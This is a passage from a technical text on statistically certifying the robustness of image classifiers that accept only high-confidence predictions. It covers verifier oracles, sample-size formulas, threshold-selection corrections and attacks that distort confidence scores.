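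| 10% | 900 | 4,590 | 46,030 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 45,900 | 460,300 |

These are averages, so a given sample may contain fewer accepted inputs than expected. A 95% chance of getting at least 459 accepted inputs requires drawing about 525 inputs at an acceptance rate of 90% and about 49,500 at 1%.

A strict threshold increases the need for data more than the need for computation. At an acceptance rate of 1%, the classifier has to score 45,900 inputs, but each score takes one ordinary prediction, and the oracle still runs only 459 times. Where inputs are scarce, as with medical images of a rare disease, there may be too few to use a high threshold. The draws also have to be independent, so several frames from one video or several noisy copies of one image don't count as separate inputs.

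### What the oracle's errors do to the bound

The calculation assumes the oracle is correct. In practice, the bound applies to whatever event the oracle detects, and some oracles report too few fragile inputs and others too many.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is an attack that moves an input in many small steps, each in a direction that makes the current class less likely. Blohm and colleagues used up to 200 steps for MNIST digits and up to 500 smaller steps for CIFAR-10, and recorded the distance at which the class first changed. As with any attack, this distance may be larger than the true radius but never smaller. If PGD finds nothing within ρ for any of 459 accepted inputs, then, with 99% statistical confidence, *this attack with these settings* succeeds on fewer than 1% of accepted inputs. A larger sample would lower that 1% limit but would not make the attack stronger. If PGD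 finds only four in five of the fragile inputs, up to 1.25% of accepted inputs could be fragile even though the attack succeeds on no more than 1%, and nobody knows what share it finds for a large network.

auto_LiRPA is an incomplete verifier, meaning that it may be unable to prove a true claim. It encloses each bend in the network between straight lines and combines them into a linear function that the logit margin cannot fall below. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, describe the final step for several methods of this kind. If every pixel can change by up to ρ, the lowest value of the linear function is its value at the original input minus ρ times the sum of its absolute coefficients. With a value of 3 and a sum of 50, the margin stays above 0.5 for ρ = 0.05, so the input is robust. The lines fit less tightly as ρ grows, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer. In a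 deep network, the lowest value may be negative even though no perturbation changes the class. auto_LiRPA therefore understates the radius. A bound based on it is sound but can be much too high.

Athavale and colleagues checked pairs of inputs with Marabou, a complete verifier, which means that it settles every case given enough time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that complete verifiers take exponential time and that incomplete ones lose precision on deep networks.

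Blohm and colleagues' settings show how the choice of oracle limits the guarantee one can afford.

| Oracle | Error in the radius | Inputs checked | Limit on the failure rate | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Can be too large | 989,534 | 1% | 9.5 million parameters |
| auto_LiRPA | Can be too small | 31,635 | 5% | 1.7 million parameters |
| Marabou | Rounded down by the search | About 21,000 | 7% | 39,000 parameters |

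On the smallest network, auto_LiRPA took roughly a thousand times as long per image as PGD, judging by the reported runtimes. Marabou was run only as an additional example because it requires so much computation. Part of that computation goes into finding the radius itself, since both verifiers have to test a series of distances. When ρ is fixed in advance, one query per accepted input is enough, and a few hundred queries may be feasible where tens of thousands of searches are not.

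### Combining oracles

One can run the faster methods first and use the complete verifier only on the inputs they leave unsettled. Suppose there are 1,000 accepted inputs. auto_LiRPA proves 960 of them robust, and PGD finds adversarial perturbations for 6 of the other 40. Marabou then proves 28 robust and 2 fragile, and times out on the last 4.

| Inputs counted as fragile | k | Upper bound at 99% | Covers |
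|---|---|---|---|
| Those PGD changed | 6 | 1.5% | This attack only |
| Those auto_LiRPA could not prove robust | 40 | 5.7% | Every perturbation within ρ |
| Those proved fragile or left undecided by all three | 12 | 2.3% | Every perturbation within ρ |

Running Marabou on 34 inputs cuts the sound bound from 5.7% to 2.3%. The four undecided inputs have to count as fragile. Dropping them would mean assuming they are fragile no more often than the rest, and that may be false because inputs close to the decision boundary are often the hardest to decide.

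How much a complete verifier helps depends on the network. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable radii for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on a set of German traffic signs. For such networks, an operator may have only the 1.5% and 5.7% figures. Publishing both is more informative than publishing either alone, provided the operator makes clear that the lower figure is not a bound on fragility.

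### Sampling as the oracle

Some verifiers sample random perturbations of the input instead of searching for a worst case. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) estimates the probability that a random perturbation violates a property, using a technique for rare events because ordinary sampling would almost never find a violation. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar quantity, called adversarial density, and reports certifying large networks within an hour.

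Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, apply sampling to object detectors, which find and label objects in a photograph. They estimate that even basic bound propagation, the approach behind auto_LiRPA, could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for such a network. Their guarantee has two error terms, α and β. With probability at least 1 − β, the object is still detected under at least a fraction 1 − α of random perturbations. They reach 98% for both 1 − α and 1 − β with 37,000 samples per input, where two earlier methods would need over 11 million and over 100 million.

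Most of those samples are needed to enclose the detector's entire output. For a classifier, the only question is whether the class changes, so the zero-failure formula gives the same two figures with 194 random perturbations. An oracle of this kind calls an input fragile if any of the 194 changes its class.

"Fragile" now has a weaker meaning, that more than 2% of random perturbations change the class. An input can pass even if an attacker could easily find a perturbation that changes its class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited because it depends on an assumed distribution of perturbations.

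The oracle's own error also has to enter the calculation. An input that is fragile in this weaker sense still passes the test with a probability of up to β. If a share p of the accepted inputs is fragile, the oracle reports at least p(1 − β) of them, so an upper bound of r on the reported rate implies

p ≤ r / (1 − β).

With r = 1% and β = 0.02, the true rate is at most 1.02%. Planning for a reported rate of 0.98% brings this bound back to 1% and requires 468 accepted inputs, nine more than before. The formula requires fresh random perturbations for each input, because a single set used throughout could miss the same kind of fragile input every time.

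This correction is much less demanding than requiring all the certificates to be true at once. For 459 certificates to all hold with 99% probability, β would have to be about 0.00002 for each. Because the formula uses a count of inputs, a few false certificates are acceptable as long as their rate is known.

An operator who only wants to know how often random noise, for example from a camera sensor, changes an accepted prediction does not need an inner sample. The operator can perturb each accepted input once and count how many predictions change, and 459 unchanged predictions show a rate below 1%. The larger inner sample is only useful for showing that failures are not concentrated in a few inputs whose predictions change often.

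In PROVEN, Weng and colleagues take the linear function described above and compute how likely it is to stay positive when the perturbation is random. Allowing 0.01% of perturbations to fail increased the certified distance by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. They call the remaining 99.99% a confidence level, although it is a share of perturbations and does not depend on sample size. The calculation involves no sampling and so adds no β, but any looseness in the linear bounds carries over to the result. *BaB-prob* (2025) confirmed on two toy networks that PROVEN fails to certify some true claims. Its own method splits the problem into smaller cases and certified all of those claims, but it estimates some probabilities by sampling, which introduces statistical error.

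*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to tighten the bounds of methods like auto_LiRPA. This increased the certified distance by a factor of up to 3.31, but the answers hold with a probability of at least 99% instead of certainty. If the 99% applies separately to each fragile input, β is 0.01 and the same correction applies.

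### Bounding the radius instead of the rate

One can also fix the failure rate and find the radius the classifier achieves. Kielhöfer and colleagues define the robustness margin, a distance in the input space unrelated to the logit margin, as a quantile of the radius. For a permitted failure rate of 5%, it is the radius that 95% of inputs meet or exceed. They argue that a tolerable failure rate is easier to choose than a perturbation size, because choosing a perturbation size takes expert knowledge of both the application and verification.

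Their non-parametric estimator sorts the measured radii and uses two of them as the ends of an interval. A guarantee needs only the lower end, and the sample-size table shows which radius to use. If 1% of accepted inputs have a radius below q, the chance that all 459 sampled radii are at least q is less than 1%. The smallest of 459 radii is therefore a lower bound on the 1% quantile with 99% statistical confidence. With 662 accepted inputs, the operator can use the second-smallest radius, and with 1,307, the sixth-smallest. The operator has to fix the position in the sorted list in advance, but not ρ, which is read from the sample. This method requires an oracle that returns a radius for each input instead of a yes or no.

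Their parametric estimator assumes that the logarithms of the radii are normally distributed. It computes a confidence interval for the quantile from the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. If the assumption holds, the estimator should need less data because it uses every radius, not just the smallest few.

They compared the non-parametric and parametric estimators on three MNIST networks, using radii that a complete verifier had measured for up to 1,000 images. They drew 1,000 samples at each sample size tested, ranging from 10 to 850 radii. The non-parametric estimator needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger 5% quantile, while the parametric one needed about 100. With fewer than 20 images, the non-parametric estimator often favoured one of two equally robust networks. This isn't surprising, since ten radii have a 60% chance of all lying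 above the 5% quantile, in which case even the smallest is too high.

The saving depends on the assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Bosman and colleagues found that the radii of 11 of 12 fully connected MNIST networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution. But most of the adversarially trained networks they examined did not fit, and convolutional networks generally did not either, however they were trained. The assumption is therefore unreliable for adversarially trained networks, where a confidence-conditioned guarantee is most promising because there is the best evidence that a threshold on the score or margin works.

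Both studies measured radii for correctly classified images at every confidence score, but applying a threshold can change the distribution of radii. If the radii of all inputs are log-normal and the threshold removes mostly small ones, the remaining radii will generally not be log-normal. The fit also depends mainly on typical inputs, while the guarantee concerns the most fragile ones. Suppose 2% of accepted inputs form a separate cluster with tiny radii. A sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and a curve fitted to the other radii would not reveal the cluster. A sample of 459 would miss it about once in 10,000 times. The parametric estimator is therefore better suited to comparing networks or planning a sample than to producing the certificate, which can be computed from the sorted radii without assuming a distribution.

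## Choosing the threshold from the sample

A bound for one threshold fixed in advance does not help an operator who wants to choose the threshold from the sample. The operator usually wants the lowest threshold that meets the limit, because it accepts the most inputs. Trying several thresholds on one certification sample gives several chances of a false bound, so the calculation has to allow for all of them.

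### Why the best-looking threshold overstates certainty

Suppose an operator draws 5,000 inputs and wants the lowest of four thresholds at which fewer than 1% of accepted inputs are fragile, with δ = 0.01. The table gives invented counts for each threshold and the Clopper–Pearson bounds computed with δ and δ/4.

| κ | Accepted | Fragile | Observed rate | Bound, δ = 0.01 | Bound, δ = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
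| 0.80 | 4,200 | 84 | 2.0% | 2.56% | 2.69% |
| 0.90 | 3,500 | 35 | 1.0% | 1.47% | 1.57% |
| 0.95 | 2,600 | 13 | 0.5% | 0.93% | 1.03% |
| 0.99 | 1,200 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.70% | 0.84% |

With the full δ, the lowest threshold with a bound under 1% is 0.95, where the bound on the fragile share of accepted inputs is 0.93%. This bound can't be reported with 99% statistical confidence, because that level applies only to a single bound chosen before anyone saw the counts. Each of the four bounds has up to a 1% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 4%. The search is also more likely to select a threshold at which the sample happens to contain too few fragile inputs.

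The accepted sets overlap, so the bounds tend to fail together and the true figure is below 4%. The two tests also overlapped in the earlier example, where the operator continued from 459 inputs to 662, and the chance of a false certificate was 1.6%, not 2%.

### Dividing the error probability

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. Each of the four bounds then has an error probability of 0.0025, and all four hold simultaneously with 99% statistical confidence. The bound at 0.95 rises to 1.03%, just over the limit, so the operator has to use 0.99, which lowers the acceptance rate from 52% to 24%.

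An equivalent calculation uses p-values. A threshold's p-value is the chance of finding at most the observed number of fragile inputs if the true rate were exactly 1%. The threshold passes if its p-value is no larger than its share of δ. The p-value is 0.0037 at κ = 0.95 and 0.0005 at κ = 0.99.

The correction requires only modestly more samples if the operator plans for it. The threshold of 0.95 would have passed with 15 fragile inputs among 3,000 accepted ones, the same observed rate of 0.5%. In a plan that allows no fragile inputs, dividing δ by four raises the required number of accepted inputs from 459 to 597. The sample size depends on the logarithm of δ, so even thousands of simultaneous claims can be practical. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies which components of an image network belong to an explanation of its behaviour. It makes 3,840 decisions at once and needs only about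 twice as many samples as it would without the correction.

### Testing from the strictest threshold down

The operator can run every test at the full level δ by fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) recommends this procedure, called fixed-sequence testing, when one end of the range is known to be safer. For confidence thresholds, the natural order is from strictest to loosest.

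In the invented case, 0.99 passes with a bound of 0.70%, 0.95 passes with 0.93%, and 0.90 fails with 1.47%. The operator stops there without testing 0.80. Both 0.99 and 0.95 now have valid certificates, so the operator may choose either one.

No correction is needed for testing several thresholds. The procedure can issue a false certificate only if it passes the first threshold in the order whose true failure rate is too high, because testing stops if that threshold fails. The probability that it passes is at most δ. The certificate covers only the limit set in advance, so the operator should report the failure rate as below 1%, not as the 0.93% from the table.

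The procedure can fail if the first threshold accepts too few inputs. Suppose the list began with a threshold of 0.999 that accepted 300 inputs, none of them fragile. The bound would be 1.5%, since 300 inputs are too few to show a rate below 1%, and testing would stop with nothing certified. The operator may skip thresholds that accept fewer than 459 inputs, because that decision uses only the number of accepted inputs and not the oracle's results. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly exclude thresholds that accept fewer than 25 of 5,000 images when choosing from a thousand candidates for an ImageNet classifier.

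They also allow several starting points that share δ. With starts at 0.999 and 0.95, each test has an error probability of 0.005. The test at 0.999 fails, but the test at 0.95 passes because its p-value of 0.0037 is below 0.005. Using several starts helps if the most confident inputs may be more fragile than those just below them. The operator can also choose a better testing order by using the fragile-share curve, drawn from separate inputs.

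### Selective classification and attack settings

These methods come from selective classification, in which a classifier declines to predict when its score is low. They are usually used to limit the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Fragility is also a yes-or-no outcome, so the same calculations work if one counts fragile inputs instead of errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, find the threshold by binary search. They sort the m sampled scores and compute the exact binomial bound at the middle one, then try a looser threshold if the bound meets the error limit and a stricter one if it doesn't. The search takes about log₂ m steps, and each step gets an equal share of δ. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 images, δ = 0.001 and a 1% error limit, the resulting classifier accepted 78.6% of separate test images and misclassified 0.92%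 of the ones it accepted.

For the 5,000 invented inputs, the search would have 13 steps, each with an error probability of 0.00077. A threshold of 0.99 meets this standard, but 0.95 does not. The proof also has a gap, because it treats each step's threshold as fixed when every threshold after the first depends on the errors found so far. A strict version would divide δ among all the thresholds the search could reach, which is nearly every score in the sample. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes the same method as a search from high scores to low ones. If a search in that order used a list of thresholds fixed in advance and stopped at the first failure, it would not need to divide δ.

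In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) certify that an attack succeeds on less than a set share of inputs whatever settings the attacker chooses, such as the number and size of the steps. The claim must therefore hold for every setting, not just for one that the operator selects. They compute a p-value for each setting and use the largest. This needs no correction for testing many settings, because a false certificate would require a setting with too high a success rate to pass its own test. They apply the method to nine ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 images, a 10% limit on the success rate and an error probability of 5%. They don't use a confidence threshold.

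Their guarantee assumes that the attacker uses the same settings for every input. Suppose three settings succeed on 13, 11 and 9 of the 2,600 inputs accepted at 0.95, and 16 inputs are vulnerable to at least one of them. The bound is 0.93% for the most successful single setting, but 1.08% if the attacker can choose the best setting for each input. The robustness radius allows for any perturbation of each input, so an operator who certifies fragility should count all 16.

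### Covering every threshold and radius at once

Blohm and colleagues need no list of thresholds and do not fix the required radius. They plot each input as a point in a plane, with its confidence score on one axis and its robustness radius on the other. For a given threshold κ and required radius ρ, the inputs that are both accepted (score at least κ) and fragile (radius below ρ) lie in one corner of the plane. The joint failure probability is the probability that a random input falls in that corner.

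A sample is called an ε-net if it has at least one point in every corner whose probability is ε or more. Any corner that contains no points of an ε-net therefore has probability below ε. This holds for all corners simultaneously, so the operator can look at the results first and then choose any κ and ρ whose corner is empty.

The method allows no fragile inputs in the chosen corner. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the alternative, an ε-approximation, in which the share of sampled points in every region is within ε of that region's true probability. This would allow some fragile inputs, but the sample size grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For the values of ε that Blohm and colleagues use, it would require far too many samples.

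### Deriving the sample size

Suppose a corner has probability at least ε but contains none of the s sampled inputs. A second sample of the same size should have about sε or more points in that corner. The chance that it has fewer than sε/2 there is at most e^(−sε/8), which is tiny for the sample sizes involved.

The two samples together contain 2s inputs, and the first sample is a random half of them. If the corner contains at least sε/2 of the 2s inputs, the probability that all of those in the corner are in the second sample is at most 2^(−sε/2), the probability that a fair coin comes up heads sε/2 times in a row.

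This has to hold for every corner, but many corners contain the same pooled inputs. The set of inputs in a corner depends only on the lowest score and the largest radius among them, so there are at most (2s)² different sets. Multiplying this number by the chance for a single corner, and correcting for the small chance in the first step, limits the probability that the sample is not an ε-net:

(2s)² · 2^(−sε/2) / (1 − e^(−sε/8)) ≤ δ′.

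Blohm and colleagues set δ′ to δ/2, because they need the other half for the acceptance rate. Taking logarithms gives their formula for the sample size:

s ≥ 2/(ε ln 2) · [ ln(1/δ′) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)) ].

The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the VC dimension of the corners, the largest number of points from which the corners can pick out every possible subset. They can do this for two points if one has both the higher score and the larger radius. They cannot do it for any three points, because a corner that contains both the point with the lowest score and the point with the largest radius contains all three. The formula does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the network size.

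The sample size s appears on both sides of the formula, so one has to solve for it numerically. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the smallest solution is 989,533, one less than the 989,534 that Blohm and colleagues use. With their number, sε/2 is about 49.5, and 2^(−49.5) is about 1.3 × 10^−15. Multiplying that by the number of different sets of pooled inputs, about 3.9 × 10^12, gives 0.005, as required. For ε = 0.0025, the smallest solution is 31,634, again one less than their 31,635.

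### From the joint probability to the conditional rate

To bound the conditional failure rate, one divides ε by a lower bound on the acceptance rate, which Blohm and colleagues call p_min. They fix p_min in advance and calculate the highest threshold, κ_max, at which the sample still supports it. One sorts the sampled scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position i, where i is the largest whole number below

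s(1 − p_min) − √( 2s(1 − p_min) · ln(2/δ) ).

The paper's Lemma 4.3 describes κ_max as the ith-largest score, but its proof counts from the smallest. With 989,534 inputs and p_min = 0.01, i is 976,416, so 13,118 sampled inputs, or 1.3%, rank above κ_max. The margin above 1% allows for sampling error, but it is wider than necessary because the formula uses an approximation. An exact binomial calculation would require only about 10,150 inputs at or above the threshold, so κ_max could be somewhat higher.

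Theorem 4.4 combines the two parts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every κ up to κ_max and every ρ whose corner is empty satisfy

Pr( rob(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ ) < ε / p_min.

This gives the limits of 1% for the larger sample and, with p_min = 0.05, 5% for the smaller one.

Different combinations of ε and p_min can give the same limit. The table shows the approximate sample size for a limit of 1% with δ = 0.01.

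| Minimum acceptance rate p_min | Joint bound ε | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 990,000 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 178,000 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 85,000 |
| 25% | 0.0025 | 32,000 |

An operator who does not need very strict thresholds can therefore avoid drawing most of the sample. Raising the statistical confidence by cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 in the first row requires only about 7% more samples, because the number of corners accounts for most of the sample size.

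### Using the actual acceptance rate

Dividing by p_min makes the limit looser than necessary when the chosen threshold accepts far more inputs than the minimum. Dividing by the threshold's actual acceptance rate gives a tighter limit. But because the operator chooses the threshold after seeing the scores, the lower bound on that rate has to hold for every threshold at once.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides such a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, no threshold's true acceptance rate is lower than its observed rate by more than

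√( ln(2/δ) / (2s) ).

For δ = 0.01, this is 0.16 percentage points with 989,534 inputs and 0.92 percentage points with 31,635. It can replace the calculation of κ_max without using any more of δ.

| Observed acceptance rate | Limit with 989,534 inputs | Limit with 31,635 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.013% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 0.020% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 2.8% |
| Fixed p_min, as in Theorem 4.4 | 1% | 5% |

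The smaller sample thus gives a limit well below 1% for any threshold that accepts at least half of the inputs. This matters most when the verifier is slow, because a larger sample may take too long to verify.

### What the larger sample buys

With the threshold and radius fixed in advance, showing a failure rate below 1% takes only 459 oracle runs, and about 45,900 draws if the threshold accepts 1% of inputs. The method of Blohm and colleagues draws over 20 times as many inputs for the same limit and runs the oracle on all of them. In return, the operator can choose both κ and ρ after seeing the results. (An operator who will never use a threshold below 0.90 can skip the oracle for inputs that score less, because no corner of interest contains them.)

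Most of the extra inputs are needed because the radius can vary. If ρ is fixed and only κ varies, the corners are nested, because lowering κ only adds inputs to the corner. Every corner with a probability of at least ε then contains the smallest such corner, so the sample is an ε-net for these corners if it has at least one point in the smallest. The chance that it has none is at most (1 − ε)^s, the same bound as for a single fixed threshold. For ε = 0.0001 and δ′ = 0.005, this requires 52,981 inputs instead of 989,534.

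The operator can extend this to a list of radii by dividing δ′ among them. For a thousand radii fixed in advance, the operator needs about 122,000 inputs, an eighth of the number for the ε-net. The only drawback is that the certified radius must come from the list. Some oracles can return only a few different radii. Blohm and colleagues, for example, find the radius with Marabou in a six-step binary search, which has at most 64 possible results. About 2,600 inputs would then support the same guarantee as the roughly 21,000 they used, which could make a complete verifier practical for small networks.

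If some fragile inputs are likely at every threshold, fixed-sequence testing is usually better. In the invented case, all four corners contain fragile inputs, so the ε-net method certifies none of the four thresholds at that radius. It could certify a smaller radius, but 5,000 inputs support only a joint bound of about 1.4%, which limits the conditional failure rate to roughly 6% at an acceptance rate of 24%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found that bounds covering all options at once perform poorly. In a simulation with 5,000 data points and 1,000 candidates, their uniform bound certified nothing even at the loosest limit they tried, while fixed-sequence testing and the Bonferroni correction succeeded.

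### A certified radius for each threshold

Because the guarantee covers all radii, one sample gives a certified radius for every threshold up to κ_max. Blohm and colleagues define a map M, where M(κ) is the smallest radius among the sampled inputs that score at least κ. No sampled input has both a score of at least κ and a radius below M(κ), so the corner is empty and the theorem applies. The map is undefined above κ_max.

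Suppose the sample contained only five inputs (far too few for a real guarantee, but enough to show the calculation).

| Score | Radius | M at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The map never falls as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold can only remove inputs from the set over which the minimum is taken. However robust the other inputs are, one fragile input with a high score can determine the whole map. For example, if a sixth input had a score of 0.999 and a radius of 0.002, M would drop to 0.002 at every score in the table.

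A larger sample is more likely to include an input that the classifier labels with high confidence but that lies almost on a decision boundary, perhaps because the image is corrupted. If one input in 100,000 is like this, a sample of 31,635 has a 27% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 989,534 almost certainly includes several. One such input reduces the certified radius to almost zero, even though the true failure rate at a useful radius may be far below 1%. Discarding the input after seeing its radius would invalidate the guarantee. The operator can instead use fixed-sequence testing on a fresh sample, with a plan that allows for a few failures.

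The pseudocode for building the map skips sampled inputs that score above κ_max, but the definition of M includes them. An implementation should follow the definition, because a fragile input that scores above κ_max also belongs to the accepted set at every lower threshold.

The theorem, like any threshold guarantee, does not apply to a single score, so the value of M at a new input's own score cannot be treated as that input's certified radius. Blohm and colleagues therefore also bound the probability that a random input has a radius below the value of M at its own score. The map is a staircase, and the area under it is covered by one corner for each step. Each corner is empty, so its probability is below ε. If |M| is the number of steps, the total probability is below |M|ε.

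With 20 steps and ε = 0.0001, fewer than 0.2% of inputs violate the map. The violations may still cluster at a few scores. Rounding the radii down to fewer distinct values reduces |M| and tightens the bound, but makes the certified radii slightly smaller.

### The experiments

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks. They trained each of four architectures, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, five times with ordinary training and five times with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They built a map from each certification sample and checked it against 10,000 separate test images. For every threshold up to κ_max, they calculated the share of accepted test images whose radius was below M(κ), and compared the highest share with ε/p_min.

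The guarantee failed on the test images in 19 of 230 runs. If each run had a 1% chance of a false guarantee, one would expect at most two or three failures, so 19 is too many to attribute to unlucky samples. One likely cause is that the certification samples were noisy copies of held-out images rather than independent draws from the source of the test images.

The test is also imprecise at high thresholds. If the test images have similar scores to the sampled ones, only about 130 of the 10,000 are accepted at κ_max in the runs with PGD. Two fragile images among those 130 would give an estimated rate of 1.5%, above the 1% limit, even if the true rate were below it. Some of the 19 violations may therefore be false alarms. The test is more reliable at lower thresholds because more images are accepted.

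Blohm and colleagues also counted the test images that violate the map at the image's own confidence score. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 55 images did, or 0.55%. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 test images, the |M|ε bound allows an average of less than one violation per step, so the map would need more than 50 steps to account for all 55. They acknowledge the apparent violation of the bound but note that the map still fits the test images closely.

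All the experiments ran on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. The oracle accounts for nearly all the computation, since building the map only requires sorting the sample. On the smallest network, a full run with auto_LiRPA took about 30 times as long as one with PGD, even though it checked far fewer images.

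## When attacks or new data change the scores

The bounds so far apply to clean inputs, scored before any perturbation. A deployed system instead scores the input it receives, which someone may already have perturbed, and compares that score with the threshold. The sampling theorems also assume that future inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the certification sample. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that this assumption fails once an attacker can alter the inputs.

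### What a perturbation can do to a decision

The conditional failure rate covers an attacker who perturbs a clean input that scores at least κ, because the robustness radius accounts for every perturbation smaller than ρ. In the invented table of 1,000 inputs, 16 of the 800 accepted inputs are fragile, so an attacker who starts from a random accepted input has a 2% chance of being able to change its class. An attacker with a copy of the classifier and a supply of images can instead search for a fragile input, which takes about 50 attempts on average, and then submit it repeatedly.

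The conditional failure rate does not cover inputs that score below κ when clean. In the same table, 90 of the 200 rejected inputs are fragile. In the worst case, an attacker could give all 90 a different class with a score above κ, and also change the class of the 16 fragile accepted inputs. The system would then accept 890 inputs, 106 of them (about 12%) with a changed class, while the certified 2% would still hold for the 800 inputs accepted when clean.

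A perturbation can also push an input's confidence score below κ, so that the system rejects an input it would have accepted. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, accepts 8,000 and sends the rest to human reviewers. An attacker who makes it reject a tenth of the inputs it would have accepted raises the reviewers' daily load from 2,000 to 2,800.

For perturbations within ρ, the table shows how each case counts under Athavale and colleagues' asymmetric and symmetric definitions and under the conditional failure rate.

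| Clean input | After the perturbation | Asymmetric | Symmetric | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above κ | Different class, above κ | Ruled out | Ruled out | Limited |
| Above κ | Different class, below κ | Ruled out | Allowed | Limited |
| Above κ | Same class, below κ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Below κ | Different class, above κ | Ruled out | Allowed | Not covered |
| Below κ | Same class, above κ | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |

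Even the asymmetric definition permits the last case. Suppose a classifier labels a loan application "good" with a score of 0.60, which would normally send it to a reviewer. If a small change raises the score to 0.95, the system approves the loan automatically. The class hasn't changed, so no robustness guarantee has failed.

An operator can use sampling to bound how often the fourth case can occur, in which a low-scoring input gets a new class and a high score. The operator runs the relaxed check of Afzal and colleagues, which ignores a change of class if the new class scores below κ, on a random sample of all inputs, including rejected ones. If all 459 inputs in a sample pass, then with 99% statistical confidence an attacker can turn fewer than 1% of clean inputs into accepted predictions of another class. If the system in use accepts at least 80% of its inputs, these predictions make up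 less than 1.25% of those it accepts. The drawback is that the oracle must also search around low-scoring inputs, where failures are more common.

Another option is to run a verifier on each input as it arrives. If the received input has a radius of at least ρ, any original less than ρ away has the same class, whatever its score. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz call this online certification in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021). They contrast it with offline figures, which hold only if the data in use match the evaluation data. Online certification requires one verifier run per prediction. It also gives attackers a new target, because the system has to use its fallback when the verifier can't prove robustness. Lorenz and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training data can plant a hidden trigger that reduces the share of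 certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. The existing defences they adapted had little or no effect.

### Attacks on the score alone

Emde and colleagues measured how far an attacker can distort a classifier's calibration without changing any predicted class. Their four attacks raise or lower the score of either the true class or the predicted class. The table gives the calibration error, computed with groups of equal size, for an ImageNet network when each pixel may change by at most 2/255.

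| Aim of the attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Lower the score of the true class | 47.2% | 11.6% |
| Raise the score of the true class | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| Lower the score of the predicted class | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Raise the score of the predicted class | 23.7% | 0.9% |

Lowering the score of the true class does the most damage to the ordinary network because correct predictions lose confidence while wrong ones tend to gain it, so a high score becomes a sign of error. Adversarial training limits the damage on ImageNet, but the network starts with a higher calibration error. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a calibration error of 20.7% before any attack, higher than the 18.8% the ordinary network reached under the most damaging attack.

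Some attacks improve calibration. An attack that raised the predicted class's score reduced the calibration error of the adversarially trained ImageNet network from 9.0% to 0.9%, presumably because its scores had been too low. An operator who looks only at calibration error would see an improvement, even though the attack may have pushed many doubtful predictions over the threshold. Emde and colleagues do not report how many inputs cross a given threshold, so the effect on acceptance rates is unknown.

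### Training a network to lose confidence under attack

One defence is designed to lower the confidence score when a perturbation changes the predicted class, rather than to prevent the change. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) train a network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The target for a clean image is full confidence in the correct class, while the target for an attacked image moves towards equal probabilities for all classes as the perturbation grows. The weight on the correct label is (1 − d)^10, where d is the perturbation's size as a fraction of the largest allowed in training. This weight is about 0.35 for d = 0.1 and 0.001 for d = 0.5, so the network learns to lose confidence quickly as the perturbation grows.

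The system then rejects images that score below a threshold, which Stutz and colleagues set so that it rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Their error measure applies the threshold to the perturbed image, as a deployed system would. Among the images that at least one perturbation can get past the threshold, it is the share that can get past with a wrong class. An image with a low clean score is therefore included if an attack can raise its score above the threshold. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The networks in the last two columns were trained only on perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel.

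| Data and perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.03 per pixel | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 0.06 per pixel | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, Euclidean distance 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 per pixel | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 per pixel | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

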